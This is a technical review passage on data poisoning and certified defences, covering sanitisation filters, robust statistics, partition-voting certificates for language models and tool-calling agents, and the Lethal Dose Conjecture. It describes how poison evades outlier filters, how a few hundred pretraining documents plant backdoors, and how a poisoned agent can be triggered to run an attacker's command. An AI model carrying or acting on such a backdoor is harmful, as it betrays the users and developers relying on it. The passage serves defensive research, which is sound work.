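Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. They then had it estimate the centres from the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Class centres | Added poison | Error without poison | Highest error under attack | Certified bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s | known | 30% | 1% | 4% or less | 7% |
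| Dogfish | known | 30% | 1% | 4% or less | 10% |
| IMDB | known | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |
| MNIST 1s and 7s | estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% | – |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% | – |

When the centres are known, the bounds on the two image datasets cover far more poison than pointwise certificates usually do. On the 1s and 7s, the bound holds for any set of up to about 3,900 added images that pass the filter.

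The same filter gave little protection on the IMDB dataset. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. The centres of the two classes lie close together, and the irrelevant words give an attacker many ways to build harmful reviews that pass both tests. The calculated bounds for text were also well above the damage the attacks did, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts.

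When the filter estimates the centres, poison can move them. On the 1s and 7s, the attack shifted one centre enough to rotate the line between the two, so the filter accepted images it would otherwise have rejected. This takes a lot of poison, and with up to 5%, the calculated loss on these digits was at most 0.12. The calculation uses a random search to find the worst attack, so that figure isn't strictly proven.

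### Filters that learn from poisoned data

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters, all fitted to the poisoned data. Two used the class centres, as above. Of the other three, one rejected examples that were fitted badly by a model trained on all the data, another rejected examples far from their nearest neighbours, and the third rejected examples that departed from the main patterns in the data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

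Earlier attacks failed against these filters, but attacks designed to evade them succeeded. With 3% added poison, error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter the defender used. For Enron, 3% is about 124 emails.

These filters learn what normal data looks like from a dataset that includes the poison. A group of similar malicious emails can look normal because each has close neighbours and training strongly favours fitting them all. Class centres are harder to move with so little poison, but an attacker can still choose examples that fall just inside the limits. Koh and colleagues conclude that outlier detectors are well suited to independent errors, such as faulty measurements, but not to an attacker's coordinated examples.

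Some datasets held up much better. One of the attacks barely affected the 1s and 7s and raised error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found a similar pattern without a filter. With 3% poison, the best known attacks added less than four percentage points to the error on the 1s and 7s, about nine on Dogfish and over 30 on Enron. For idealised data in which each class follows a bell curve, they prove that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little and the attacker has few permitted examples to choose from. Improving the features may therefore help a defender more than improving the filter.

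### Guarantees from robust statistics

Robust statistics studies how to estimate quantities such as averages when some of the data is bad. Its guarantees require an assumption about the clean data, such as a limit on its spread, and apply to a defender who sees only the poisoned set.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters examples by their effect on training. The defender trains a model in the usual way and computes each example's gradient at the final parameters. Poisoned examples can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction, which makes the gradients across the dataset vary unusually widely along that direction. Sever finds the direction of greatest variation, scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and removes some of the highest scorers. The defender retrains and repeats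 these steps until the variation falls below a threshold.

The theorem assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, for every setting of the parameters. The attacker may replace a share ε of the examples with anything. If the loss is convex and the parameters lie within a distance r of the origin, then with probability at least 90% Sever returns a model whose average loss on the clean distribution exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

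(σ√ε + γ)r,

where γ measures how far ordinary training stops short of the optimum.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d. Simple outlier removal can tolerate poisoning of only about 1/√d of the data. For a linear spam filter with Enron's 5,116 words, that is about 1.4%, ignoring constants.

But the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it gives a rate rather than a number like the 7% above. The defender also needs to know σ, which describes clean data that perhaps nobody has seen. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, under weaker assumptions, the excess loss grows with ε^(1/4). When 1% of the data is poisoned, this factor is about 0.32. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proves a bound that grows with √ε for the same loss, assuming a limit on the spread of the inputs.

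Sever performed better in tests than its theorem guarantees. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on the Enron email dataset using attacks from Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, the worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. With 3% poison, six of 48 attacks raised the error well above 7%, to as much as 13.5%. In these attacks, the model at first classified some malicious emails correctly, so they had zero gradient and Sever could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4%. In these tests, Sever removed a fixed share of examples in each round instead of following the theorem's random rule, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

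### Bounds on the error rate itself

Learning theorists bound the share of wrong answers directly. Like Balcan and colleagues, they usually assume that some rule in a known class labels all the clean data correctly. Suppose an attacker replaces 100 of 10,000 emails, a share η of 1%. The true rule disagrees with at most 100 of the observed labels, so the rule in the class that fits best also disagrees with at most 100. All 100 of its mistakes could be on genuine emails, and it might also misclassify the 100 genuine emails that the attacker removed. It can be wrong about up to 200 of the original 10,000 emails, a share of 2η. With enough data, its error rate on new emails is at most slightly above 2η.

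Finding the rule that fits best can take far too long, even for linear rules. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) get close to 2η without having to find that rule. They assume that the clean inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and that simple polynomials approximate the rules well. Their filter looks for polynomials whose average on the observed data is much larger than the clean distribution allows, and removes the examples responsible. The paper also gives a guarantee for training sets in which most examples are malicious.

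No learner that always gives the same answer to the same input can improve on an error of 2η in general, but Blanc showed in April 2026 that a learner that randomises its answers can. Suppose two rules disagree about 2% of emails and the learner can't tell from the data which rule is true. If it picks one rule, it could be wrong about all of those emails. If it tosses a coin for each of them, it gets half of them wrong on average, so its expected error is 1%.

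For each rule that might be the true one, Blanc's method estimates how much of the data an attacker would have had to replace to produce the observed set. It then finds a randomised predictor whose disagreement with each rule exceeds that rule's estimate by at most a small margin. The estimate for the true rule is at most about η, so the predictor's error is also at most about η. The method requires knowing how the clean inputs are distributed, or having a trustworthy unlabelled sample of them. Without that information, the best possible guarantee is 1.5η.

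Blanc's method for reaching η wasn't computationally efficient. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) gives a version that runs in polynomial time if the defender has a program that finds the best-fitting rule for a dataset. It also gives a version that doesn't need such a program, under assumptions similar to those of the 2025 paper.

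This is the strongest guarantee of its kind, but it isn't yet practical. For linear rules on d features, the running time of the second version grows roughly as d^(1/α²), where α is the error allowed on top of η. With α = 0.1, the exponent is around 100. It would also be hard to get a trustworthy sample of emails for a spam filter, with or without labels.

### Models that keep learning

These guarantees assume that the defender trains once on a fixed dataset. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that updates after every new example, while an attacker watches and adapts. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker.

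They bound the average loss over the long run. Let θ be the current model, θ′ the next one and ℓ(θ) the current loss. Suppose there is a function λ and a number B such that, for every model and every permitted poison,

ℓ(θ) ≤ B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)].

Adding this up over many updates cancels almost all the λ terms, because each update's θ′ is the next update's θ. The long-run average loss is therefore at most B. The defender searches for the λ that gives the smallest B.

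So far, Bose and colleagues can do this search only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. The search also requires knowing the distribution of the clean data, so they choose the learner's settings by testing them on many simulated distributions.

### What a loan applicant can learn from each guarantee

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide 100,000 loan applications a year and has a guarantee that the model's average error is at most 1%. The model could still make about 1,000 wrong decisions, and an attacker might cause one of them for a particular applicant. Suya and colleagues note that attacks on a known individual or group may be more realistic than attacks on overall accuracy.

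With a pointwise certificate of radius 20, the applicant would know that no attacker caused the refusal by inserting or deleting up to 20 training examples. The refusal could still be a mistake that the model would have made anyway, and the 1% in the average bound includes such mistakes.

Pointwise certificates can also be averaged over a test set. Certified accuracy is one such average, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* bounds the average test loss by bounding each example's loss separately. An average bound can't be converted back into guarantees for individual examples.

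The proof that 2η is the limit for learners that don't randomise shows how unevenly errors can be spread across inputs. As Blanc describes it, the two rules that can't be told apart from the data disagree about only one input. For the bank, this could be a type of applicant who makes up 2% of applications and whose training examples, after an attack on 1% of the data, are half approvals and half refusals. A model that gives all these applicants the same answer might be wrong about every one. The randomised learner decides each of their applications with a coin toss, which brings the average error down to 1%. A DPA ensemble would probably be almost evenly split on them, but the bank could at least see from the small certified radius that it shouldn't rely on the model for these decisions.

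## How far do the guarantees reach in language models?

The certificates described so far cover a single output, usually a label from a short list. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and adds one. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000^100 possible replies of 100 tokens.

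Choosing the next token is a classification task, so a trainer could use DPA for it and have base models trained on separate partitions vote on each token. But *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) shows that this doesn't certify a whole reply. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If poison changes the third token, every base model continues from a different text, and the original votes on the tenth token no longer apply.

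Another problem is that many of the possible replies mean the same thing. A guarantee that poisoning cannot change any token therefore rules out harmless rewording as strictly as dangerous advice.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. A reply is stable if no poisoning attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. This matters for laboratory instructions, where 2.3 grams must not become 2.2. A reply is valid if no attack within the budget can turn it into a particular harmful output.

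Suppose a model recommends cleaning a surface with bleach and water. If poisoned training data makes the reply start with "To" instead of "You", it breaks stability but does no harm. If it makes the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, the user could breathe in toxic gas.

Validity is easier to guarantee, because forcing one particular token takes at least as many changes to the training data as forcing any change at all. But someone has to list the harmful outputs, which is practical when a model chooses from a fixed set of actions. It is harder in free text, where a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't cover "combine ammonia and bleach".

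### Ten votes and a harmful token

Suppose ten base models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". "Water" gets six votes, "soap" three, "detergent" one and "ammonia" none. An attacker who controls two of the "water" models can switch their votes to "soap", which then wins by five votes to four. The output is therefore stable against only one changed vote.

Making "ammonia" win is harder. If the attacker captures three "water" models, then "water", "soap" and "ammonia" each get three votes. The attacker must capture a fourth model unless ties go to "ammonia".

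In general, let v_t be the number of votes the harmful token already has. After n captures it has v_t + n votes, and every other token must have fewer. If ties go against the harmful token, the attack can succeed only if

Σ max(0, v_c − (v_t + n − 1)) ≤ n,

where the sum runs over every other token c and v_c is its number of votes. With n = 3, the attacker would have to remove four votes from "water" and one from "soap", but three captures can remove only three. With n = 4, removing three votes from "water" is enough.

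Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), follows the attacker's best strategy. It moves votes from the leading token to the harmful token until the leader ties with the second token, then takes votes from both until they tie with the third, and so on. TPA returns 3 in this example because it allows for a tie being broken in the attacker's favor.

The printed formula for TPA is wrong when the harmful token already has votes, because it counts all the votes the token needs instead of only those the attacker must add. If "soap" were the harmful token, two captures would elect it, but the formula gives five. Subtracting the three votes "soap" already has gives the right answer. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity results below are too high.

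### From one token to a whole reply

To certify a longer reply, the ensemble adds each winning token to the text before the base models vote again. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text, so the second token's certificate also holds. The same argument covers each later token. The whole reply is therefore certified up to the smallest budget certified for any of its tokens.

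For validity, the trainer takes a harmful phrase and, for each token, assumes that the earlier ones are already in place. TPA then calculates how many changes it would take to force that token. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number over all positions. This is sound but more cautious than necessary, because the attacker has to force every token in the phrase. If "mix" takes one change and "ammonia" takes four, the whole phrase takes at least four, but the method uses one.

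Voting on every token is slow because no model can continue until all of them have voted. Ghitu and Wicker also have each model write a phrase independently, then take one vote on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth as much computation. But longer phrases split the vote more, since two phrases that differ by one word count as different choices.

In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models tended to end up giving the same stock refusals, such as apologising and declining to help. Part of this robustness therefore comes from models that have stopped giving useful answers.

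A third certificate covers several prompts at once. This matters because a user who doubts a reply might ask "Are you sure?", and the attacker then has to control the second reply as well. Ghitu and Wicker adapt Chen and colleagues' collective certificate to bound how many of a set of prompts one poisoned dataset can affect. Their program treats the prompts as fixed, but in a real conversation the second prompt includes the first reply, which the attacker may have changed.

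### Certifying which tool an agent calls

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance to send a payment. Ghitu and Wicker trained agents on 50,000 examples covering 150 tools. They split the examples into 500 partitions of 100 and built an ensemble by fine-tuning a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each partition. They counted every valid tool call except the ensemble's choice as harmful, so validity here is close to stability.

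The median radius was 249, so for the median request an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training set. That is about 125 altered examples, since altering one counts as two changes. The maximum radius with 500 models is 250, so nearly all the models must have agreed on the tool.

The ensemble chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Since the median radius is almost at the maximum, many of the wrong choices probably have large radii too.

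Each request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. A company with enough processors could run all 500 models at the same time and cut this to 0.3 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, which made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

These budgets count examples, but a developer may buy fine-tuning data from a few suppliers, and a dishonest supplier could poison everything it delivers. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate model on each supplier's data. These models together generate new replies to the training prompts, under rules that favour what they agree on, and a single new model is trained on the replies. Running this final model takes no more computation than running an ordinary one.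 In tests, it kept the skills that the suppliers' data had in common and lost much of the unwanted behaviour that came from only one supplier.

The voting theorem doesn't cover the final model, because a dishonest supplier still provides some of the prompts and can influence the wording of many replies. A developer who wants a certificate could put each supplier's examples in a single partition and keep the ensemble. The radius would then be measured in suppliers, and with five suppliers it could be at most 2.

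### Preference training with 20 models

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People mark the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a method such as direct preference optimisation makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred ones. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such comparisons into 20 partitions and trained ensembles based on three small open models.

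The table shows how often the first token of a reply could be certified, with each prompt considered separately. The first token matters because many attacks on chatbots work by getting the reply to begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". For validity, the harmful token is the first token of an unsafe reply from the dataset.

| Model | Changes | Stable, ordinary vote | Stable, with run-off | Valid, ordinary vote |
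|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

With 20 models and an ordinary vote, only a unanimous result is stable against nine changes. A run-off keeps many more prompts stable at nine changes, more even than are valid with an ordinary vote. A token that can't change also can't become an unsafe one, so at this budget the run-off may also protect better against harmful replies.

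The guarantees cover only short stretches of text. The run-off certified the first three to five tokens on average against five changes, but only about one token against nine. The validity certificates covered more tokens. They guarantee that, with the earlier tokens of the unsafe reply already in place, an attacker can't force the next one. This held for an average of 18 to 22 tokens against five changes and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

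Ghitu and Wicker also give collective results for batches of 100 prompts. Against five changes, the first token was guaranteed to stay the same for 71.6% of prompts with OLMo, 54.4% with Gemma and 70.0% with Qwen. These figures are one to nine percentage points higher than the separate results for the ordinary vote.

The collective validity figures against nine changes are much higher, at 99.0%, 95.5% and 92.6%, and are hard to reconcile with the separate results. An attacker with nine changes controls nine of the 20 models on every prompt in the batch. If the votes on a prompt were split 16 to 4 against the unsafe token, that token would win under nearly four-fifths of the possible choices of nine models. With Gemma, about a third of prompts already lacked a validity certificate at seven changes, so controlling one set of nine models should affect far more of a batch than the 4.5% that the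 collective figure allows.

An error in the printed program could explain the difference. The program lets the attacker gain only from models that already vote for the unsafe token, whereas in the proof the attacker gains only from models that don't.

Ensembles also resisted a known backdoor attack that was too large for any of these certificates to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons so that a trigger phrase made the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.7% of the time on ensembles. Each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps and the single models for 5,000, so the shorter training may explain part of the improvement.

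### Random sampling and fixed votes

DPA's theorem requires a base model to give the same vote whenever its partition is unchanged. But language models usually pick each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

Ghitu and Wicker used a temperature of 0.25 in the stability tests and 0.15 in the validity tests. A token that is half as likely as another at the standard temperature of 1 is one-sixteenth as likely at 0.25 and about one-hundredth as likely at 0.15. Most votes would therefore stay the same if the models voted again, but some would change, which could alter a close result without any poison.

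The theorem still applies if the trainer fixes the random numbers in advance for each model and each position in the reply. Each model's vote then depends only on its partition, the prompt and the text so far. The certificate covers the reply that those random numbers produce, and a reply sampled with new ones needs its own certificate. Sampling at zero temperature avoids the problem because it uses no random numbers.

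### Bounds for flipped preferences

An attacker who can't add comparisons might still flip some, so that the worse reply is marked as better. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate a minimum number of flips that an attacker would need to produce a particular model. They assume a log-linear model, which scores each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features.

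For such a model, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector with a length of at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the clean comparisons, calculated at the parameters the attacker wants. Training settles on those parameters only if the flips cancel g, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, this is 100 flips. An attacker who will accept a model close to the target may need fewer. As with validity, the bound applies only to the target it was calculated for, and other harmful models may take fewer flips to reach.

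*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds the effect of flipping any K preference labels. The method removes the K comparisons whose flips could shift the gradient most and trains on the rest. Flipping a label reverses the direction of its shift but doesn't change the size, so the trainer can rank the comparisons without knowing which labels are wrong.

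The theorem bounds how far the gradient can be from the one that ordinary training on clean data would use. Another theorem converts this into a bound on the parameters by dividing by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly training pulls the parameters back to their best values. This requires the parameters to stay within a bounded region during training and the trainer to know an upper limit on the number of flips.

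The limit on the parameters can be very loose. For example, with 10,000 comparisons, 100 features, β = 0.1 and up to 100 flips, the published formula limits the gradient error to about 0.006 if every comparison has the largest possible effect. But the curvature is then at most 0.0001, so the parameters could move a distance of 60 or more, which is enough to reverse almost any preference. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that increases the curvature, but the penalty also moves the model away from the one that ordinary training on clean data would produce.

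Both sets of bounds rely on the log-linear assumption. In a neural network, the effect of a flip also depends on the current parameters, so the trainer can't calculate it once in advance.

### Trigger words in text classification

Certificates for text classifiers are more developed. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on the number of words in a backdoor trigger instead of the number of poisoned examples. It uses a hash function to assign every word to one of a few groups. Each base model learns from all the training texts but sees only the words in its own group. It splits a new text the same way before the models vote.

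With TextGuard, a two-word trigger can affect at most two models, however many training texts contain it. Feature Partition Aggregation protects malware detectors in a similar way. TextGuard also sorts the words within each group, so rearranging a sentence doesn't help the attacker.

When the attacker could use a one-word trigger and poison 10% of the training texts, TextGuard had a certified accuracy of 36.2% on film reviews, 60.1% on offensive messages and 75.0% on news topics. DPA certified nothing on any of them. But TextGuard's guarantee, like RAB's, compares the actual model with one trained on the same labels but without the trigger, so it doesn't cover the wrong labels that usually accompany a trigger.

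TextGuard also handles only short triggers, because splitting the vocabulary into many groups leaves each model with too few words. With seven groups, certified accuracy on offensive messages fell from 56.2% for a one-word trigger to 12.3% for a three-word trigger.

### Poison in the pretraining data

Language models are first pretrained on huge collections of text, mostly from the public web, and then go through fine-tuning and preference training. Ghitu and Wicker certify only the stages after pretraining. All of their base models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. All 500 models might then choose the attacker's tool, and the certified radius would be close to its maximum. The certificate would still be true, because the fine-tuning data didn't cause the choice.

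In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

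They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This may be another reason Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles resisted the backdoor attack, since each base model was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons.

In principle, a developer could apply DPA to pretraining. A certificate against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 partitions, even if the base models always agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and splitting those 500 ways leaves 520 million for each base model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far smaller than any they trained.

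The prospects improve with more data if the number of documents an attacker can add doesn't grow with it. With 15 trillion tokens, each of the 500 models could have 1.5 billion parameters. But an attacker could publish more than 250 documents, and guarding against a larger number would require more partitions.

Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text weakened one only slowly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive all the steps that turn a pretrained model into an agent. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer.

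When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest model. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

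This backdoor seems to need more poison than the one that produces gibberish. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the finished agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, try to certify text classifiers built on a pretrained model that may contain a backdoor. They add random noise to the model's parameters during and after fine-tuning. They also randomly edit each input, concentrating on the parts most likely to contain a trigger, and classify it by a vote among 20 noisy copies of the model.

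The theorem by He and colleagues assumes that, on inputs without a trigger, the noisy models give the same answer as a model that was never poisoned. They argue that this holds approximately if fine-tuning uses small enough steps. But small steps keep the model close to its poisoned starting point, and a developer without a clean model can't check the assumption. In tests on film reviews, the strongest attack still succeeded 45% of the time.

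## How much contamination can any defence survive?

Some attacks defeat every possible defence, because they leave the training set looking exactly as it would if the truth were different. Suppose one email in 1,000 comes from a certain supplier, and only the labels reveal whether the supplier's emails are legitimate or spam. A clean training set of 1,000 emails has about a 63% chance of containing at least one from the supplier. If the filter guesses when there are none, it classifies the supplier's next email correctly about 82% of the time.

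A training set of 50,000 emails contains about 50 from the supplier, which is plenty for a filter to learn from. But if an attacker relabels 25 of them, half are labelled legitimate and half spam, and no filter can do better than guess. Relabelling 25 emails counts as 50 changes, because each relabelling is one deletion and one insertion. A filter needs roughly 1,000 clean emails to learn about the supplier, and dividing the size of the training set by 1,000 also gives 50.

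### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that other tasks follow the same pattern. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 80%. They conjecture that, if the training set has N examples, an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by inserting or deleting on the order of N/n examples.

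With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the limit is on the order of 50 changes. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant, so the true limit could be 10 or 200. The conjecture is more useful for predicting how the limit scales. Doubling the training set, or finding a learner that needs half as many examples, should double the number of changes a defence can survive.

The limit assumes that the attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and has a budget that holds on average, not for every training set. It also assumes that the learner learns from its data, which excludes one that always gives the same answer. The value of n differs between inputs, since a handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8. Averaging the limit over many inputs gives a figure for a whole test set, but Suya and colleagues point out that this can overstate how much an attack reduces overall accuracy, because one poisoned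 dataset has to work against every input.

### The argument from total variation distance

The total variation distance δ between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. In the supplier example, let U be the distribution of emails if the supplier is legitimate and V the distribution if it sends spam. U and V differ only in the label of one email in 1,000, so δ = 0.001.

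*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves two theorems about this distance:

- Any yes-or-no test on n examples answers "yes" with probabilities that differ by at most nδ between U and V. Getting a difference of τ therefore takes at least τ/δ examples.
- An attacker can turn N examples from U into N examples from V by altering δN of them on average.

Both proofs draw examples in pairs, one from U and one from V, so that the two differ with probability δ. In the supplier example, both members of a pair are the same email, and their labels differ only if the supplier sent it. The chance that any of n pairs differs is at most nδ, and if none differs, the test gives the same answer on both samples. The attacker uses the same pairing to replace each example from U with its partner from V.

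If U and V require different labels for an input, a learner has to tell them apart to classify it correctly. That takes at least τ/δ examples, and the attacker needs δN alterations to prevent it. The two results match the conjecture when about 1/δ examples are also enough to learn the label, but the first theorem gives only a lower bound on that number.

### Where the conjecture has a proof

One proved case, Bijection Uncovering, has k equally common kinds of input and k labels, one for each kind. The learner can tell the kinds apart but doesn't know which label belongs to which kind, like a network that groups photographs of animals perfectly without knowing the animals' names. If someone swaps two labels throughout the training data, the learner's predictions must swap too.

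If the training set contains an animal of the right kind, the learner knows its name. If not, it has to choose among the names it hasn't seen, and if at least one other name is also missing, it is right at most half the time. Its chance of being right is therefore at most

1 − ½(1 − 2/k)ⁿ.

With ten kinds, reaching 90% takes at least eight examples, and in general n grows in proportion to k.

Suppose there are ten kinds, and the learner calls a cat "cat" more than one time in ten. Then there is at least one other name, such as "dog", that it gives the cat at most one time in ten. If the attacker swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set, the learner will call the cat "cat" only as often as it used to call it "dog". With k kinds, the swap changes about 2N/k of the N training examples, which is a fifth of them when k is ten. As k grows, the learner needs more examples and the attacker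 needs to change a smaller share of them.

The second proved case, Instance Memorization, resembles learning a phone book. The m inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner has to see an input to know its label. Seeing a given input takes on the order of m examples. To make the learner fail on that input, the attacker deletes every copy of it, about N/m of the N training examples.

In the paper's third case, each of k classes follows a bell curve. To change the prediction, the attacker moves the second-nearest class slightly closer to the input than the nearest one. This requires on the order of ΔN/k changes, where Δ is the total variation distance between the original and moved curves. The paper shows that learning takes at least on the order of k/Δ examples. But telling two heavily overlapping bell curves apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples, so the attack can require many more than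 N/n changes, and the proof doesn't establish the conjecture when the classes are close together.

Noisy labels cause the same problem. Suppose 51% of emails containing "invoice" are legitimate and nothing else distinguishes them from the rest. Finding the more common label with 90% confidence takes about 4,100 clean emails. With a million emails, N/n is about 244, but overturning the majority of 510,000 to 490,000 takes about 20,000 insertions. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the legitimate share approaches 50%, so no single constant can make the conjecture true for every task. The conjecture remains plausible for tasks in which a few clear examples are enough to determine the label, but nobody has proved it for real images or text.

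### What the conjecture implies for partitioning

Suppose DPA trains each base model on n of the N training examples, and the right label leads the vote by a fraction τ. There are N/n partitions, so the certified radius is about τN/(2n). If the conjecture holds and the base models learn from as few examples as possible, no defence can improve on this radius by more than a constant factor.

That constant matters a lot in practice. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 partitions, the median radius is 9, while N/n is 50. The conjecture doesn't determine whether another method could withstand 20 changes, or 50.

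A large radius also doesn't require each base model to be accurate. In the "invoice" example, 244 models trained on about 4,100 emails each would be right 90% of the time and together give a radius of about 97. A million models trained on one email each would be right only 51% of the time but give a radius of 10,000. Levine and Feizi saw a milder version of this on MNIST, where going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raised the median radius even though the base models became much less accurate. By contrast, fewer partitions were sometimes better with EnsembleCert's white-box count of label flips.

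The practical advice is to look for learners that need less data. The data augmentation test described earlier supports this, since better augmentation roughly doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs. The augmented traffic-sign models needed a quarter to a third as much data to reach the same accuracy. But they also trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200, and in smaller batches, so augmentation may not explain the whole gain.

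Conversely, a defence that clearly beats DPA should contain a more data-efficient learner. Certified nearest-neighbour classifiers had withstood more poison than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. When Wang, Levine and Feizi built DPA's base models from the same kind of classifier, with the same hand-designed image features, DPA became similarly robust.

### When the attacker's share shrinks

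Gao and colleagues had already studied a broader version of the question using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of rules is PAC learnable if a learner can, with high probability, make its error as small as desired when given enough clean examples labelled by one of those rules. Gao and colleagues asked whether a learner can still do this when the attacker knows the test input and can replace b of the m training examples.

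A certified defence can survive a growing number of replaced examples, b, as long as b grows more slowly than the number of training examples, m. The proof splits the data into about √(bm) partitions, trains a base model on each, and takes a vote. With a million examples and 100 replacements, this gives 10,000 partitions of 100 examples, and the replacements affect at most 1% of them. With 100 million examples and 1,000 replacements, each partition grows to about 316 examples and the poisoned share falls to about 0.3%. The base models therefore become more accurate while the attacker controls a smaller share of them.

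If the attacker can't predict the learner's random choices, a single model is enough. A random sample of 100 training examples from the million contains none of the 100 poisoned ones about 99% of the time, although training on such a sample provides no certificate.

The result changes when the attacker can alter a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues consider points on two parallel circles, one labelled positive and the other negative. The attacker picks a target, which can be almost any point, and flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane still separates the new labels perfectly, so any learner that eventually learns every linear rule will learn this one too and misclassify the target.

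A learner can avoid this problem if it is allowed some error even on clean data. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if the attacker can replace a share η of the data, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

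The factor d reflects the advantage of knowing the target. Suppose mail comes from 100 equally common senders, each of which is either always legitimate or always spam. An attacker who can alter 1% of the training emails can rewrite everything the filter learns about any one sender. If the attacker must choose that sender before knowing which email is the target, the attack affects only about 1% of future mail.

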